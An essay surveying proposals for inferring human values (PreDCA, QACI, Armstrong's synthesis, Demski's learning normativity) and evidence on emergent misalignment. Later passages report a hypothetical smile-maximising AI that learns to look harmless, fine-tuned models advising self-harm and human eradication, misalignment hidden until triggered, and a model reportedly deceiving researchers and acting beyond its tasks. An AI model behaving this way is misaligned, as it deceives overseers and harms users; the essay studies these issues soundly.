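Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, proposed a rule called PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. She later renamed it Physicalist Superimitation, and then Computational Superimitation. The rule builds on a framework from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, in which the AI's hypotheses cover both the physical world and the outputs of programs. These hypotheses use sets of probability distributions, so the AI can be unsure about the probabilities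 themselves.

The AI concludes that the world contains a given program if the world would look different had the program's output been different. *PreDCA*, a summary of the proposal, gives the example of a program that checks whether 2^82,589,933 − 1 is prime. If a different answer would have changed anything in the world, someone or something is running that check.

This lets Kosoy and Appel handle changing ontologies. They attach value to computations rather than physical states, so the AI can replace atoms with quantum fields in its model and still check whether the same computation is running. For the AI that is supposed to make diamonds, the relevant computations would be simulations of the physics in which somebody defined "diamond".

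The method originally had a side effect that Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Their mathematics can establish that a computation is running but never that it isn't, so no goal can be defined so that an extra computation makes an outcome worse. A selfish agent would therefore have to regard death as the worst possible outcome and extra copies of itself as an improvement. Kosoy and Appel admitted that people don't seem to be like this, since they can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy later called the monotonicity principle by far the biggest issue with the framework, and reported a solution that seemed satisfactory.

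To find its user, the AI looks for agents among the running programs. In the original version, it keeps only its "precursors", the agents that could have prevented the AI's existence by acting differently. Kosoy's status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), suggests starting the AI in a room with one person, who sees everything it outputs while it watches them through a camera. No other agent has such a tight causal loop with the AI. The AI discards any hypothesis that has no user or more than one. The AI infers its goal from the person as they were before it could influence them, so it gains nothing by changing them afterwards.

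The original version also needed a classifier to reject hypotheses in which the AI's makers are hostile simulators, and Kosoy had no concrete plan for building one. By 2023 she hoped to prove that the AI and its user would arrive at similar beliefs, so neither could fall for a simulation the other would reject, but this is still a conjecture.

### Scoring the user's possible goals

To infer what the user wants, the AI gives each utility function U a weight proportional to

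2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well at U as the user's own).

A goal gets more weight if it is simple and if the user achieves it much better than chance. On a logarithmic scale, its score in bits is log2(1/Pr) − K(U).

Suppose the user makes 10,000 choices with two options each, and the shortest program for the user's policy takes 3,000 bits. The user's real goal takes 500 bits, and one random policy in 2^2000 achieves it as well as the user does. That goal scores 2,000 − 500 = 1,500. Under a reward of zero, all policies do equally well, so the probability that a random policy matches the user is 1 and the score is about 0. Under the negated goal, nearly every random policy does better than the user, so the score is about −500. Both alternatives score lower than the real goal because the formula assumes that people pursue their goals better than chance. If someone consistently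 did worse than chance, the formula would favor the opposite of their real goal.

Kosoy says she argues the opposite of Armstrong and Mindermann's view that behaviour alone cannot reveal a utility function. Their theorem still holds, because the better-than-chance assumption is normative. The disagreement is about how to measure simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the combined length of the planner and the reward, and the degenerate pairs are simple by that measure. Kosoy's formula counts only the length of the goal against it and counts the difficulty of achieving it in its favour, so a planner that ignores its reward gains nothing from being short.

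In the comments under *PreDCA*, a reader asked what "random" means here. If all sequences of choices are equally likely, the AI can assign the user the goal "act exactly like this policy", which is worth 1 for a perfect match and 0 otherwise. Stating this goal takes about 3,000 bits, but only one random policy in 2^10,000 achieves it, so it scores 10,000 − 3,000 = 7,000 and beats the real goal. This is the same reading that made the chocolate buyer fully rational. More data makes the problem worse, because the number of choices grows while the description of the user's brain stays the same length.

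Oesterheld's rule can fail in the same way. Suppose a structure of 10,000 two-valued cells takes 3,000 bits to describe and is one of 2^8000 structures that satisfy a 500-bit utility function equally well. If the imagined agent picks evenly among those, the utility function gets a weight of 2^−500 × 2^−8000 = 2^−8500, while the goal of being exactly this structure gets 2^−3000. Oesterheld expected the prior P(u) to penalise goals tailored to a structure, but here the penalty is 5,500 bits too small.

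### Which policies count as random

Kosoy and Appel had already written that it makes sense to choose a simplicity prior over policies. A random policy drawn from that prior matches the user's 3,000-bit policy exactly with a probability of about 2^−3000, and the copycat goal scores 3,000 − 3,000 = 0. The replies to the reader's question treat the problem as solved.

However, a simplicity prior based on length alone is not enough. Given a computable model of the world, a program could try every policy and use the one that does best at U. This program is at most a fixed amount longer than the 500-bit goal, to cover the search and the world model, so about one random policy in 2^500 does at least as well as the user. The real goal then also scores about 0, and the AI cannot reliably distinguish it from the copycat goal or from no goal.

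Kosoy met this difficulty in earlier work on measuring how goal-directed an agent is, and found two ways around it. One is to count the time and memory a program uses as well as its length, which heavily penalizes an exhaustive search. The other is to judge policies by an uncomputable prior over worlds, so that no program can find the best policy. Suppose that, with computation counted, a policy needs at least 2,600 bits to do as well as the user. The real goal then scores about 2,600 − 500 = 2,100, which is the highest score.

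| Goal | All policies equally likely | Simplicity prior, length only | Simplicity prior, computation included |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's real goal | 1,500 | About 0 | About 2,100 |
| Act exactly like the user | 7,000 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Zero reward | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| The real goal negated | About −500 | About −500 | About −500 |

So the formula can work, but only with the right prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that Kosoy's measure of agency will eventually need priors and complexity measures suited to limited computation, and lists finding them as an open problem. In a follow-up, Kosoy called her main line of work on this problem "still very much open".

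### What else Kosoy's rule leaves unfinished

Even a good prior might leave several goals equally likely. Kosoy conjectured that if an ideal agent behaves identically under two computable utility functions, the two must be essentially the same. She has since marked the conjecture as false in its stated form, though other versions might be true. She also expects the inference to be accurate only in the limit of a perfect agent, who by definition needs no help. With a real person, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out what the AI gains by pursuing it more competently. Her best idea so far is to model the AI as having more computing power than the person, but she has not worked out how the gains and errors compare.

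Another comment under *PreDCA* concerns ideal values. Suppose one utility function measures happiness by chemical states of the brain, and a better one also penalises keeping everybody happy in vats. Ordinary human behaviour might serve both about equally well. If the cruder function is 100 bits shorter, it gets 2^100 times the weight. The formula would then return a simplified version of what people pursue now, whereas the ambitious form requires what they would value on reflection. Ku's program at least has a step for that reflection.

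Many readers also object that people have no utility function. Kosoy replies that asking whether an AI is "aligned" only makes sense if people have more or less well-defined values. She compares such values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astrophysics even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a good reason to start with a simple model of people. But drawing the sun's edge slightly differently barely moves its centre of mass, and nobody has shown that inferred values are that stable.

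In 2023, Kosoy described the whole protocol as informal. She planned to first solve the underlying problems in the theory of agents, then build a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, and then relax those assumptions step by step.

### Asking a person, or assembling values from parts

QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), by Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson (2023), avoids inferring values from behaviour. A person receives a file containing a question and some time later saves another file containing an answer. The AI has to locate both files in its model of the world and work out what the person would have answered to a different question. The person can pass subproblems to further imagined copies, and the final answer specifies how the AI should score its actions. This resembles the envelope that Armstrong and colleagues used to stop an AI from influencing its own reward.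 The normative assumption is that this person's considered answer deserves to be followed, even if it contains mistakes. Leake and Persson wrote much of the rule as mathematics, using simplicity to decide which part of the world counts as the file. It is uncertain whether that would pick out the right file and whether the imagined copies would reach a good answer.

Armstrong's research agenda for synthesising human preferences (2019) starts from the mental models that people use when they compare situations. Someone who imagines being embarrassed at a party and wants to avoid it has a partial preference, which covers only what that person is imagining. Armstrong proposes to collect many partial preferences, weight them by strength, adjust the result using people's preferences about their own preferences, and combine everything into one utility function. He assumes that preferences consist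 of such comparisons. He doesn't explain how to find mental models in a brain, and several of the weights depend on the designer's judgement. He doubts that there is a single correct result, so he aims for an adequate one that avoids disasters.

### How much "satisfactory" has to mean

Yudkowsky's claim can be true only if a satisfactory rule for getting a utility function from a world model must be precise and also come with good reason to believe that its output is what people value. If precision were enough, the claim would have been false from the start, because anybody could have completed Oesterheld's formula by choosing a programming language for the prior, a model of rational choice and a cut-off for the sums. The rule doesn't have to be practical to run, because Yudkowsky wrote "in principle". The standard also shouldn't require certainty, because no proposal could ever meet it.

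One way to apply this standard is to try a rule on small invented cases where the right goal is known in advance, such as the user with 10,000 choices. A rule that fails there is unlikely to succeed with real people. Kosoy's formula fails with two of the three priors in the table, and nobody has fully specified the third. Ku's program is the most complete of the proposals, but there is little evidence about what it would return even in simple cases. People have proposed rules for the ambitious form, but by this standard it was still unsolved after all five proposals.

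The proposals help less with the narrow form, because most of them try to recover everything a person values and have no step for picking out one limited task. Kosoy reportedly thinks Yudkowsky's strawberry task is harder than full alignment, because people's values already exist in the world for an AI to find, but nobody's brain contains a goal like that task. QACI could return such a task if the person wrote one as the answer, but the person would then have to solve the problem the meta-rule was supposed to solve.

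## Training a system to find the rule instead of writing it

If people can't write a satisfactory meta-rule, a program called a meta-meta-rule might search for one. It would try many ways of turning data about people into a goal and pick one. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had proposed a workable version of this either, even in principle. The only proposal was to define a channel that signals correctness and run program induction on it, searching for a program that reproduces the signals. He thought this was unlikely to work directly, because the people controlling the channel are fallible and fragile.

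His other worry, which would remain even if the channel were perfect, is that the search may return a rule that is neither compact nor readable. Nobody could then check the rule itself, so the only evidence for it would be good behaviour during development, which may not last. Yudkowsky's example is the rule that something good has just happened if the humans smiled. In a 2016 talk he described how an AI with this goal might develop. At first it can get smiles only by making people happy. When it becomes smarter, it suggests giving them heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. It then looks for a way to make brains produce more of their own opiates. Once it can predict that the programmers would object, it tries to look harmless.

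Some invented numbers show why more testing of the same kind may not help. Suppose the smile rule is 200 bits shorter than the intended rule, so a simplicity prior favours it by 200 bits, and suppose people label outcomes correctly nine times in ten. Each outcome on which the two rules disagree then shifts the odds towards the intended rule by an average of 0.8 × log2(9) ≈ 2.5 bits, so about 80 such outcomes would cancel the smile rule's advantage. But a weak AI never produces a smile without making somebody happy, so the rules agree on every outcome seen during development, and a million more examples of that kind would leave the odds unchanged.

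### Language models as learned meta-rules

Training a language model is the closest practical example of this kind of search. A developer first trains a network to predict an enormous amount of human text. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer adjusts the first network so that its answers score well. Some developers also write down principles and have a model grade answers against them. The finished system works out a task from a request and the information it has about the situation, so it acts as a learned meta-rule.

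Both of Yudkowsky's worries apply to this process. Ratings are a correctness channel, but raters make mistakes and sometimes prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one. The learned rule consists of billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. Even when principles are written down, nobody can simply read how the network interprets them.

The comparison is weaker in two other ways. Program induction starts with no knowledge of people, while training on ratings starts with a network already trained on text about forced smiles and drug addiction. The data therefore includes cases where smiling doesn't match wellbeing long before any AI can cause them. The outputs also differ, since a language model produces text and actions, whereas Yudkowsky asked for ideal values, or for a task that a very capable AI could safely carry out in the physical world.

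### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Matthew Barnett based a reply on the head start from human text in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 was probably on its way to an adequate solution to the value identification problem, which is to obtain an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. By "adequate" he meant about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He argued that the model's knowledge is in a usable form because anybody can ask it about an outcome and read its answer. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AIs to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cared about human values. A year later he added that language models usually do what the user meant, whereas people around 2015 had feared an AI that would pursue a flawed goal to the letter. He based this on general experience with the models,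 not a measurement.

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans approve of. He said the difficulty was getting something as complicated as human values into an AI's preferences. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked what anyone gained by querying an AI, since an AI could always have queried a human. Someone in the thread answered that a human adviser is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

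This distinction between knowing and caring matters for safety, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's 2017 claim, because a satisfactory meta-rule could exist even if nobody knew how to make an AI care about the rule's output.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gave an answer that bears on the claim. He thought the hard part of specifying values was finding concepts that remain good when a powerful optimiser pursues them, which takes more than everyday judgement such as knowing whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. In his view, ordinary people can't state such concepts directly, but careful people could point to them indirectly, for example by asking for whatever they would endorse on reflection. If a superintelligence relied on a language model's picture of human reflection instead of actual humans, small errors in that picture could lead to large differences in the outcome.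 Soares also said that learning values was not all that hard if such indirection worked, and that most of the alignment problem was pointing an AI at any goal at all.

Barnett's proposal is therefore a real candidate for a meta-rule. The program that queries the model can be very short because the complexity is in the training text. Human-level judgement falls short of the ideal values that the ambitious form requires, but it might be enough for the narrow form. Yudkowsky objected that the training text doesn't contain the values he would want in such an AI, like low impact, because humans don't have them. Another participant answered that people do write about these concepts. That is true, but nobody has watched a low-impact nanotechnology project, so the text contains no real example of the strawberry task done well.

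Another argument in the thread is that better knowledge may not make the intended goal more likely to emerge from training. Suppose that, given a model's knowledge, "what people want" takes 60 bits to specify and "what people will rate highly" takes 40. A better model might reduce these to 30 and 10, but the gap would still be 20 bits, so a search that favours short rules would still favour the second goal by about a million to one. Stephen McAleese questioned whether knowledge and preference are really separate in these systems. He pointed out that developers build the reward model from the pretrained language model, so it should contain all of that model's knowledge. But that knowledge need not determine the reward model's scores, and the ratings may reward something other than what people want.

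### Whether human text supplies the missing assumptions

Writing is a form of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too, and an AI that learns from text still needs normative assumptions. Human text can supply most of the content of those assumptions, because people write a great deal about which behaviour is a mistake. In the chocolate example, a model trained on text about anchoring can report that an irrelevant number distorted the buyer's bids and that the bar is probably worth about £4. But people might write such things only to sound sensible, and the text alone can't give a reason to trust it. Somebody has to decide to take the writers at their word, and developers do this when they choose raters and principles.

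Charlie Steiner, who writes about alignment, argued for less hand-design in a response to Armstrong's research agenda. Image recognition improved when researchers replaced hand-designed features with larger models and more computing power, and Steiner suspected that value learning would go the same way. But he thought that training an AI only to predict people would fail. People express their values in terms like "healthy", but a sufficiently powerful predictor does better with a more detailed description, such as the state of every organ. With present medicine, acting on either description leads to much the same choices. With better technology, somebody who wants to be healthy might happily become a cyborg, but an AI that had learned to preserve the person's organs would prevent it.

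A commenter suggested having the AI find all the reasonable ways to extend its examples, invent cases where those extensions give different answers, and ask people about those cases. In the smile example, this would produce the outcomes missing from development. Steiner doubted that people's answers about remote futures would be reliable. He also distinguished predicting more answers of the same kind from extending a pattern to new cases. A system that has learned to write 0 to 20 in binary has used at most five digits and may fail at 33, which needs six.

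Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes a way to extend values to new cases. He is confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, although he has never seen that stranger react to one, because a scorpion threatens other things that people value. An AI could likewise infer some values from others. De Font-Reaulx defines the value of an outcome o as

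V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is its intrinsic value and Impact(o, x) is the expected value of x's happening or not happening if o occurs, minus the same expected value if o does not occur.

His example is a woman called Miriam who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose that catching flu is worth −100 to her and staying well is worth 0, and that she believes the vaccination cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 4. The impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If the vaccination itself is worth −1 because it hurts, its total value is 5. An AI that recorded only that Miriam values vaccination would favour vaccinating her even if she were already immune, but this formula would give a value of −1 in that case. The formula would also help with the smile rule, because an AI that knew people mostly value smiles as signs of happiness would have no reason to produce them with drugs.

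The method needs a correct list of what people value for its own sake, and it assumes that their other values follow from their beliefs by something like an expected-value calculation. This is another normative assumption. Miriam's behaviour also fits a wish to please her doctor. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when a value rests on a false belief, as with a person who smokes only because they think it is harmless. He offers an argument with a formula and reports no experiment.

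### Learning when no feedback is fully reliable

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, starts from the assumption that any piece of feedback may be wrong. In *Learning Normativity* he compares the problem to learning a language. Children hear some incorrect sentences, adults sometimes correct them wrongly, and every grammar rule people can state has exceptions, yet nearly everyone learns to speak correctly. A language model that only imitates text, however, also learns to reproduce its typing errors.

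Demski describes the regress behind Yudkowsky's meta-meta-rules. Designers who have an AI learn human values must specify how it should learn, and if they have it learn that too, they need a rule for learning to learn. Each step helps but leaves a new rule to specify. Demski proposes a single system that learns at all levels at once, so that what it learns at one level carries over to the others.

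His first sketch uses agents called quantilizers. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of options thought to be safe and picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1 per cent, rather than always taking the option with the highest score. If one option in a million is catastrophic, the chance of picking one is at most one in 10,000, however wrong the scores are. In Demski's version, quantilizers also choose the scoring function, the safe distribution and the percentage.

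Demski also wants people to be able to correct a system's thinking before it leads to a bad result. An ordinary Bayesian learner handles this badly. Suppose it gives a harmful hypothesis a probability of 0.2, a near-copy of it 0.2, and a harmless one 0.6. If people rule out the first, the near-copy rises to 0.25 when it ought to fall. His later post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, explains that a separate supervising component is no solution because it would itself be exempt from correction. He would instead have the hypotheses judge one another and themselves, but it is unclear how to update such a system.

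Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that nobody had even the seed of a proposal beyond program induction on a correctness channel. Demski's sketch is such a seed, though he presents it only as an initial attempt. It depends on the system interpreting feedback reasonably well from the start, because a system that misinterprets early feedback can misinterpret the corrections too. People would also need tools to inspect the system's reasoning, so the sketch does not solve the problem of unreadable rules.

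### How trained behaviour carries over to new situations

Experiments have since shown that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported training OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. In reply to prompts unrelated to programming, the model then told some users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The original test had only eight questions, and another AI model graded the answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, where training on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

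In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a broader and better-controlled test. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. They left out test items from the same subject area as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

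These results support Yudkowsky's worry in one respect. The insecure code was consistent with both a narrow rule about code and a much broader one, and nobody chose which the model would learn. But the training data in these experiments were deliberately bad, and the controls showed no sign, within the range tested, that training on good answers leads to similar trouble.

It may also be possible to predict how a learned rule will generalise without being able to read it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared 822 test prompts with the harmful training data by the internal activity each produced in the original model. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after training. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 settings, using whichever layer of each network predicted best. Changing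 the format of the same content from advice to code, or the reverse, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before the harmful training helps predict its later answers. Developers could use such forecasts to decide where to test, but a correlation of this size leaves many exceptions.

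The evidence closest to the smile example comes from attempts to remove the misalignment. According to Domingues and colleagues, some of these attempts only hide it, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a particular context triggers the misalignment. Good behaviour in development is then a poor guide to behaviour in use, even though the model has not planned to deceive anyone.

In September 2026, OpenAI's own tests caught a problem with its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before release. The company confirmed that it would not release the model, which had been planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had reportedly failed to follow instructions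 in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. So nine years after Yudkowsky's page, a leading developer's training could still produce a rule that the developer did not want. The case is also evidence that testing can work, because the bad behaviour appeared during development, but it doesn't show how often a model passes such tests and fails later.
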